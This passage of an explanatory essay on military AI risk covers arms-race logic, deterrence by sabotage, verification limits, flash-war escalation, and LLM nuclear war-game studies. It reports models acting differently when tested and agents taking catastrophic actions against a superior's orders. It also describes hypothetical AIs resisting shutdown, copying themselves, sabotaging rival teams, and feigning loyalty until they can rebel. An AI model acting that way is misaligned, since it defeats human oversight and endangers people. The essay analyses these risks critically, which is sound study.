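Losing control of AI is a risk with no counterpart in earlier arms races. A race leaves less time for research on preventing misalignment and draws people and money away from it. It encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety. It also makes the outcome depend on the least careful project, which can go ahead even if all the others hold back. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

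The danger of losing control changes the other two. In an ordinary arms race, a country that fears coming second can protect itself by building faster. If the winner cannot control what it has built, coming first does not protect it, and building faster makes the result worse for both countries. A decisive advantage might put one power above all the others, as Rendall and colleagues say, but that power could be the AI. Strategists usually ask which country superintelligence would favour in a war, and the answer matters much less if neither country would command it.

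The risk of losing control of superintelligence also gives each country a reason to want its rivals to handle the technology competently. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to give away solutions to alignment for the same reason. Warning leaders about the risk has a drawback, however, because those who think of superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. They are also unlikely to prepare for losing control of it.

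The reasoning is strongest when losing control would be at least as bad as defeat. That is plausible for superintelligence but much less so for a brigade's targeting software. A general could sensibly accept some risk of that software going wrong if the alternative was losing the war.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, starts from the same fear and concludes that the United States should race. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because the worst risks come in a tight race and a country well ahead could use part of its lead to take precautions. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this argument. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1.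 But racing may not produce a lead, since the rival speeds up as well. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan requires China not to attack in the meantime, and requires an American government willing to use the lead for safety. They see little interest in alignment from the Trump administration.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Its leaders don't talk or act as if it were, at least in public. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip exports, even allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated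 actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the US government believes this story.

There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's investment plan, not a state military programme, but American officials may find it hard to tell how separate the two are, and public behaviour is weak evidence about secret work.

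Even a mistaken belief could start a race. If Washington speeds up because it wrongly thinks Beijing is racing, it gives Beijing a reason to race. Chinese planners have to take statements like Donald Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", into account whether or not they describe American policy.

The doubt about China matters less for the AI that armies are adopting now. Two militaries can push each other to let machines make more decisions, for the same reasons as in the fuel-truck attack, even if neither government plans to build superintelligence.

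### A race that both sides may lose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the central assumption of those who favor racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that anyone who believes this should not want to race.

A rival state that also believed the system could defeat any foreign army would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the research would protect the lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman also think that only very rapid progress could put one state so far ahead of all the others, and rapid progress leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Finally, the few people in charge of such a powerful system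 could also overpower their own country's institutions, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma many assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration of a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by racing only if it expects its rival to race. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

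A rational government could race to build superintelligence even if it might lose control of it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, taking a one-in-ten risk with human survival because holding back looks riskier for the American state. An agreement could reverse the decision by making a Chinese project less likely, but only if Washington could check that China was complying.

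This reply works against people who expect superintelligence to decide everything at once, but it does little to persuade a general who expects AI to make his army 10 per cent better. He faces no comparable catastrophe, and if the other side's army improves by 10 per cent and his does not, he is worse off. Most of the drones and targeting programs that armies buy are closer to the general's case.

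### Nuclear weapons and the value of winning

The political scientist James Fearon rejects the assumption that Katzke and Futerman grant. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion because it can destroy cities without first defeating an army. An attacker could take that ability away from a well-prepared nuclear state only with a first strike that destroyed all its weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

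A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a brilliant planner could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender can make the strike harder with cheap decoys and random movements, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If the oceans became transparent, states could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Baikal or Superior. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

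If he is right, the winner of the race gets a better army and a richer economy but still cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. LawAI turns this into a dilemma for advocates of racing. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins.

Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, likewise stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI. Rendall and colleagues also compare humans guessing how superintelligence might defeat a deterrent to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to avoid confidence, but it cannot show that a way to defeat a deterrent exists, and Fearon's points about untestable operations apply to any planner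 that lacks the necessary information.

A more serious limit is that Fearon is writing about states, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that become threats in their own right. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, but an AI that had escaped its makers might not care about cities. His argument weakens one motive for racing but does not remove the military competition, since he allows that AI could still help an army take marginal territory.

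### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that fear of sabotage could deter states from aggressive bids for dominance in AI. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. Fujimoto and Benz liken it to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

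The threat to attack a rival's AI programme has to be effective and believable, and critics doubt that it is either. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large programme. Bombing the data centres might, but they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They do not rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A visible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improved themselves, could frighten a rival as much as those missiles did.

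Mueller points out that secret sabotage is hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, though attacks small enough to hide may achieve little. Retaliation in kind is a poor deterrent against a state that is losing the race, since that state would gladly sacrifice its own smaller programme to destroy a larger one. Nuclear vulnerability is hard to escape because a few warheads can do so much damage, but the American AI industry is large and spread among many private companies, so the government would have to keep it vulnerable on purpose.

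Other strategists at the research organisation RAND would rather lower the stakes. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if attacks can do serious harm. Neither approach would do much about software that an army has already copied into thousands of drones, where a saboteur has no single place to strike.

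### What inspectors can and cannot check

Hostile states have managed to limit weapons before. Fujimoto and Benz point to the treaties on anti-ballistic missiles, intermediate-range missiles and long-range nuclear forces that Washington and Moscow agreed during and after the Cold War. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads were arranged differently and gave off different patterns of neutrons, so experts built a detector that could tell the missiles apart without much disruption to the missile base.

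Software has no equivalent of the neutron signature. An army could set its drones to wait for human approval during an inspection and change the setting afterwards. Letting inspectors read the code might show them how to defeat the weapon. Even full access would not be enough for a system that has learned its behaviour from data, because researchers cannot yet examine the inside of a large model and produce evidence of how it will behave that all experts would accept. Tests are not a complete substitute because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the most advanced models can often detect a test and sometimes behave differently during it.

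The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI than the missile treaties, but a discouraging one, because decades of negotiation have failed to give it a formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research capability, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. All three conditions also apply to AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to put military AI on distinct hardware, or mark it in some other way, so that outsiders can at least identify what they are counting.

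Computing power is the most promising target for inspection. The most advanced models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and can each perform a limited number of calculations a second. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, suggests that inspectors could account for how a country has used its chips and try to reduce the share of use that remains unexplained. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so inspecting chips might work only for a time.

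Fujimoto and Benz want to try limiting computing power for military AI specifically, based on the still untested hypothesis that military AI is more dangerous when it uses more computing power. Such limits might reveal a giant model an army was training to plan campaigns. They would miss weapons like the Russian drone that used one widely available chip to hunt for propane tanks, and commanders facing jamming have the strongest reasons to remove human control from such weapons.

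## Rapid escalation between opposing AI systems

The argument's third premise is that military AI systems at some point act against human wishes. A flash war, in which automated forces respond to each other's attacks faster than people can intervene, would satisfy that premise even if no system had goals of its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a hypothetical flash war that starts with a single error.

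### How sensible rules produce a spiral

Suppose two countries guard a disputed border with armed drones. Each has programmed its drones to answer any attack with 50 percent more weapons than the attacker used. The rule is defensible, because a weaker reply might invite another attack and a much stronger one would look like the start of a war. The software needs five seconds to detect an attack and choose targets, and the drones need 25 seconds to reach them, so each reply lands 30 seconds after the attack it answers. Then one drone's navigation fails and it crashes into a radar across the border.

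The duty officer takes a minute to understand what is happening and four more to reach someone who can order a stop. By then the two forces have exchanged ten replies, the tenth with about 58 drones, and roughly 170 drones have struck in all.

If each reply is g times the size of the attack before it, the nth reply is gⁿ times the size of the first attack. At a ratio of 1.5 the fighting grows quickly, while at 0.8 the tenth reply is only about a tenth of the first attack and the fighting dies out. If the two countries use different ratios, the fighting dies out when the product of the ratios is below 1. For example, if one country replies at 1.5 and the other at 0.6, the product is 0.9. One country's restraint can therefore end the spiral, but that country takes more damage than it inflicts in every round, which few generals would accept. Matching each attack exactly is also unsafe if sensors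 make mistakes. If each side overcounts every attack by 10 per cent, the tenth reply is 2.6 times the size of the first attack.

Politics can also push the ratio up. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which leaders show toughness during negotiations by tightening their red lines and coding them into their drone fleets. One fleet's counter-attack then crosses a deeper red line on the other side, which sets off a larger response. Leaders find the process hard to reverse, and trying to do so makes them look weak at home. The scenario is hypothetical and offers no evidence of how likely it is, but it gives a plausible reason why governments would choose risky settings in peacetime, when toughness does them no harm.

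### The flash crash of 2010

The usual precedent is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the leading US share indices fell abruptly, losing almost $1 trillion of market value, and then rebounded. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the episode at less than half an hour, while *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) puts it at about 36 minutes. Investigators traced the fall to one very large order to sell E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 index. High-frequency trading programs then sold too, pushing prices down further.

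The Chicago exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-mini contracts for five seconds, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators added "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a single share when its price moves too far.

A trading halt works because every order passes through the exchange, which can stop all traders at the same moment, so nobody loses by stopping first. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told 80,000 Hours that war has no good equivalent because nobody can call a timeout. A government can pause its own drones but not the enemy's, and the enemy may take the pause for a malfunction or a trick. Governments can offer a ceasefire by hotline, but people at both ends have to read the message and believe it, which takes minutes. Two governments could agree beforehand that both forces will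 stop automatically after an exchange of a certain size, but each would then have to trust the other's software without being able to inspect it.

Markets can also recover on their own, because low prices attract buyers, and exchanges can cancel trades. The destruction of a radar gives no one a similar incentive to reverse the damage, and deaths can't be undone. In another respect, the comparison exaggerates the danger, because trading programs act within milliseconds, while a drone has to fly to its target. The crash therefore shows that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen between armies.

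*Dimensional Characterization* points out that markets moved to automated trading over years, then collapsed within minutes. Armies could likewise automate for a decade without a serious incident and mistake this for proof that their systems are safe together.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

People who want humans to stay in charge often cite Stanislav Petrov. He was the duty officer in a bunker outside Moscow one night in September 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov knew that the warning satellites were new, and he distrusted new technology. He also thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. By his own later account, he still thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he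 told his superiors, correctly, that the system was malfunctioning.

Scharre doubts that an automated system would have evaluated whether the sensor behind the warning was reliable or whether the attack made sense. A system programmed to retaliate on a satellite warning would have started a nuclear war that night.

But Petrov's job was only to report, and his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond if he had reported an attack. He also did nothing that only a human could do. He discounted an unproven sensor, compared the warning with what an attacker would sensibly do, and checked a second source. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that a language model trained to be cautious might reason similarly. A different officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on. The case is a stronger argument for independent evidence and time to consider it than for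 human judgement as such.

A flash war would also be harder to stop than the false alarm Petrov faced. He could prevent disaster by doubting the attack, because there was no attack. In the border example, the drones are real and every radar detects them. An officer would have to conclude that the enemy did not intend the attack while the enemy's weapons were still landing.

### AI in nuclear command

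Nuclear weapons must always fire on an authorised order and never without one. These demands conflict, since many safeguards against an accidental launch also make an authorised launch harder, and Scharre calls this the "always/never dilemma". He thinks there is a legitimate case for AI here, since it could make warnings more reliable and give leaders more time. A government that fears losing its missiles in their silos has a reason to fire them before the enemy's warheads arrive. This policy, known as launch on warning, leaves leaders only minutes to decide.

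*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also allows that autonomy could give leaders more time to decide, but says that if machines speed up conventional war, a country may fear a quick defeat and turn to nuclear weapons sooner. A flash war could then become a nuclear war even though a human gave the nuclear order. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, adds that leaders in a fast crisis may feel compelled to authorise responses before they understand the situation. She also warns that AI could make states less confident that their own weapons would survive a first strike, which would make waiting feel more dangerous.

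*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements cover the final decision, but not the information that leads to it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the services, in which AI sorts and analyses the incoming data. One of the strategy's five priorities is to include nuclear command and communications. Such a system could make false alarms harder to detect even if it had no power to launch a weapon. Petrov's call to the radar operators was useful because the radars did not depend on the satellites. If one program merges the two sources before anyone sees them, an officer may be unable to check one against the other.

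### Language models in war games

Researchers have also put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders to see whether they escalate. An early test, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day each copy could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios.

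All five models escalated at the start, even when the scenario contained no conflict, and in some runs the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, though most of the increases between the first day and the last were not statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used them in about 7 per cent, which suggests this training makes a large difference.

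In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1. They put a single AI agent under mounting pressure to see whether it would take a catastrophic action such as a nuclear strike. Some agents did so without being instructed to, and some against a superior's orders. Better reasoning did not eliminate this behavior. Because the simulations had no opposing AI, they are evidence about disobedience more than about escalation between AI systems.

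*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, came closer to a contest between machines. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

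At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for cities, in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and by Payne's main account GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule further escalated choices that were already extreme. One of those choices was a campaign of tactical strikes that the model had called "controlled" and "strictly limited".

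Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. The opponent mattered too. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, though one side slowly lost territory throughout. Whether two automated forces escalate rapidly depends on how each reacts to the other.

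### How far the set-up decides the result

Models escalated less in the largest of the newer tests. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose between courses of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, although its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had crossed the tactical threshold in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's study.

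Part of the gap comes from repetition. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. That is roughly half the share Payne found, and the rest must come from the models, the storylines and the way the players provoked each other. A low rate per decision is little reassurance to an army whose system will make thousands of decisions in a war.

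The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so an officer who asked such a system the same question twice could easily get two different recommendations. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

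Prompts can change the results even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that their leaders expected them to win, and gave them an opponent that could not retaliate, so launching always won the game. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs even though its side was already far ahead and had no need to strike. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when the prompt specified Japanese instead. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, though the escalation consisted of steps such as economic pressure and military posturing.

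Sceptics can fairly say that models will try to win a game designed around winning. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. None of these tests compared the models with people playing the same game, so they cannot show whether the models are more reckless than people. But the models' sensitivity to wording is a problem for armies as well as researchers, because a headquarters in a real war would also write prompts, set deadlines and tell the system that losing was unacceptable.

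A more basic limitation is that these experiments do not test a flash war. The models played in turns and had as long as they needed to think, so the games measure willingness to escalate but do not measure its speed. The systems most likely to start a flash war are air defences, armed drones and cyberattack programs, which may contain no language model. The arithmetic of replies in the border example is a better guide to those systems than any of the games.

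### Ammunition, distance and permission

Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that actions in their simulation happen without delay. Real forces have to move, refuel and reload. If each country in the border example has 1,000 drones ready to fly, both run short within nine minutes, and the fight ends as a border battle with heavy losses. Distance slows escalation even more. If missiles take 20 minutes to arrive, people have ample time to make a five-minute decision between one strike and the next.

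These brakes are real, but they don't always work. Distance gives no protection if a country follows a policy of launch on warning, firing as soon as it detects a launch instead of waiting for the impact. Cyberattacks have almost no travel time and use no ammunition in the ordinary sense. Running out of drones ends the fighting only if the automatic rule controls nothing else. If it also controls long-range missiles, the fighting can continue with those. The decision to connect one class of weapon to another may therefore matter more than how intelligent any single weapon is.

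An armed force could reduce the risk of rapid escalation without a treaty. It could let machines shoot down incoming missiles on their own, since this has to happen in seconds and damages nothing on the other side's territory, but require a person to approve any strike on the launch site. It could also cap the size of automatic replies, or require approval before moving to a more destructive class of weapon. Rivalry tends to erode safeguards that slow a force down, but the pressure to drop human approval for strikes is weaker, because a base or a bridge will usually still be there ten minutes later. Commanders would press for an exception for mobile launchers, which will have moved by then. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but does not know how anyone would enforce it. The vague US-Chinese understanding on human involvement does not include such a limit.

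Human approval would certainly slow a war down, but it would stop one only if the person asked had some reason to refuse.

### Who would be in charge afterwards

Most flash wars would leave humans in control of what came next. In the border example, the two governments lose control for a few minutes, but afterwards they can still negotiate, mobilise or dismiss the general who chose the settings. Under Grey and Segerie's distinction, even a war that killed millions would be catastrophic rather than existential, provided that the survivors could rebuild and govern themselves.

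Critch and Tsimerman's scenario ends differently, with the machines still fighting as the humans in each country die out, until almost nobody is left. That would require fleets that could fuel, arm and repair themselves for months without people. No army has such fleets, so today's forces would stop much sooner. A nuclear exchange could kill on that scale without self-supplying machines, but the permanent harm would then come from the nuclear weapons, and no AI system would be left in power.

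A flash war might still lead to a lasting loss of control through the lessons that governments drew from it. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline so that they could communicate faster in a future crisis. A government that had lost a border war in minutes might likewise agree to limits, or it might decide that it needed faster machines and less intervention by its officers. People would still be making that choice, however. A rule to answer drones with drones gives a machine no reason to resist being switched off, whereas a machine with goals of its own might resist.

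## Arming as a goal of the AI itself

The argument's third premise is that military AI at some point acts against human wishes. This could also happen if a system had plans of its own that required weapons, even if nobody had built it to be aggressive. The reasoning behind this fear starts from machines whose goals look harmless.

### Means to almost any end

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win at chess and which can foresee the consequences of its actions. It wins no games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines, to take computing power and energy from their owners, and to prevent anyone from changing its goal, since a robot with a different goal would win less often. Its builders could put barriers around its code, but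 Omohundro expects a sufficiently capable planner to treat those barriers as problems to solve.

Survival and resources are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any other goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. A superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would in many situations have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Humans could be one of those threats, and their bodies are a physical resource it could use.

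Neither writer thinks this behaviour is inevitable. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, concludes that designers will have to take care to prevent it. Bostrom adds that his reasoning gets complicated, in ways nobody yet fully understands, when an AI may face others as powerful as itself. Weapons would be most useful to an AI in that situation.

### From an unlimited goal to an arsenal

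In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger apply the same reasoning to an AI with rivals, roughly as follows.

1. An AI has a goal with no limit in space or time, such as protecting everyone on Earth for good.
2. Other people, states or AI systems want something incompatible with that goal, or may do so later.
3. The AI is more likely to achieve its goal if it can defeat or deter them.
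4. It therefore has a reason to acquire the means of doing so.
5. Once it arms, its rivals have a reason to arm too.

They define militarisation very broadly, as making anything that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation, as well as adopting strategies for winning a contest for world domination. They follow the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz in defining war by its effect on the enemy rather than by the equipment used. An AI could therefore militarise without owning any drones, for instance by corrupting a competitor's software. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because an AI that could sabotage a competitor might still be unable to win a war.

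The AI's first enemies are its makers, who can switch it off. States are enemies because they hold most of the world's power. Other teams may be about to build a competing AI, and stopping them could be more urgent than disarming states because a finished AI would be much harder to fight. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine the AI erasing those teams' hard drives, putting errors into their code and intimidating researchers with late-night phone calls. Any other AIs that already exist are also enemies. The AI could also arm against hypothetical enemies, such as aliens or an AI built later, so it could keep arming even with no actual opponent.

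A benevolent AI would have the same reasons to arm, because it could not protect people from dangerous AIs without some power over those AIs. If it doubted it would succeed, it might calculate that sacrificing some lives was worthwhile for the good of billions. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with communists who accepted millions of deaths for an ideal society that never arrived. They add that preparing for war can crowd out the original purpose, as when the Soviet Union spent heavily on its armed forces instead of workers' welfare. Good intentions have failed to restrain some human movements, but it doesn't follow that a machine would make the same calculation, and an AI that refused to kill under any circumstances would not.

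Most of the disagreement is over the first step, because many goals are limited. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing technology would only delay the milk. Bostrom pointed out earlier that even an AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count. But he says it would do so only if the extra checks had no downside that mattered to it, and conquering the world to make them would have large downsides.

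A program ordered to destroy certain fuel trucks before dawn has a limited goal, like the milk-fetching AI, but a strategic planning system ordered to keep the country safe does not, because its task has no end date and includes a list of enemies. The objection therefore applies to most weapons that armies use now, but not to the systems they might one day give the most authority. Designers could still give such a system narrower tasks with deadlines, although a government in a long rivalry might not want that.

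### How far behind the next AI would be

How an AI armed itself would depend on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. After a fast takeoff, one AI might be so far ahead that it could disarm everyone else by subtle means, with little fighting. A slow takeoff could leave several AIs of similar ability, which Turchin and Denkenberger expect would invest more in destructive weapons. An AI that was short of time and not yet superintelligent might also choose a crude plan, such as provoking a nuclear war, because crude plans take less computation. On this view, a slow takeoff gives humans more time to respond but makes a violent struggle more likely.

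To show that a second AI might soon follow the first, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that each succeed at a random time within one year. They put the median time between the first two successes at around eight hours. The median is actually about six hours, because short gaps are more common than long ones when successes are random. Their figure is closer to the mean, which is about 8.8 hours (8,760 hours in a year divided by 1,000).

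The number of teams affects the gap far more than this correction does. The median gap is three and a half days with 72 teams, the number of projects in the 2020 survey mentioned earlier, and about 47 days with five. All these figures assume that every team succeeds within the same year, and spreading the successes over ten years would make each gap ten times as long. Teams watch one another, so the timing of their successes may not be random. A team that learned that a rival's AI had begun improving itself might start its own before it was ready.

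How much a six-hour lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If an AI's ability doubled every week, a six-hour lead would put it about 2.5 per cent ahead of its rival. If ability doubled every hour, the leader would be 64 times as capable as its rival. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Bostrom expects the leader to pull further away over time, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that gains in intelligence may slow as an AI advances, which would let rivals catch up.

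Turchin and Denkenberger think that if many AIs appeared, they might form two camps, as in two-party politics or the cola market. These analogies are weak evidence, since many markets have one dominant company or dozens of competitors. Turchin and Denkenberger also concede that China acted largely independently during the Cold War.

Several AIs would not have to fight each other. Two with the same goals could agree that one should switch itself off, and two with compatible goals could merge. They might show each other their source code to prove that they would cooperate. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Turchin and Denkenberger object that an AI could fake its code, and that if even one AI could not prove its good faith, all of them would have a reason to arm. Arms inspectors would face the same difficulty, though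 AIs might become better than humans at examining one another.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, presents a mathematical model in which rational agents trade as long as they gain more from trade than they would from force. The same condition matters for bargaining between AIs and humans. If AIs merged, people would be spared a war between them, but would then face one stronger AI with no rival to restrain it.

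### Working with an army

Turchin and Denkenberger think that an AI that cooperated with its makers would usually beat one that rebelled, although in many stories about AI takeover the machine escapes early on. A rebel has to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easier for a small, nimble program that monitors the outside world, whereas self-improvement takes time and a larger program. Rebelling also turns the AI's makers into enemies. A cooperative AI has their protection, and they can restart it if an upgrade makes it crash.

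If so, the first AI to dominate would probably come from people who wanted dominance themselves, most likely an armed force. The AI might turn on them after they had won together. If it stayed loyal, the result would be conquest or a coup by humans, not a takeover by AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger have no data on how much faster the cooperating AI would be, and they acknowledge that companies do the most innovative work. Armed forces are also slow to adopt what those companies build. However, a government could seize a promising project, as Turchin and Denkenberger say happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. Their argument also makes good behaviour less reassuring, because a loyal system and one waiting for a better moment to rebel would both obey while they still needed human help.

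They find an early version of this future in *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. One character predicts that once the nuclear arms race reaches its limit, the only thing left to improve will be the commanders' brains. People can't upgrade those, so each superpower builds a strategic computer. As in chess, a machine that sees ten moves ahead beats one that sees eight or nine, so both computers must keep growing. They need ever more data about society and begin to direct society itself, for example by asking for more steel of a certain kind and for loans to pay for it. If a parliament stops to debate the loans, the other side may take the lead, so parliaments lose their say.

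Each of Lem's computers first demands to be enlarged, and it needs no goal beyond winning to do so, because a bigger computer plans better. The passage has been only moderately accurate as a forecast. Turchin and Denkenberger note that private companies have driven the AI race more than governments have, and the US Congress can still cut the Pentagon's budget request for autonomous warfare. But the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons includes an urgent-need waiver for the same reason Lem gives for bypassing parliaments, which is that deliberation takes time a rival could use.

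### Power-seeking through selection

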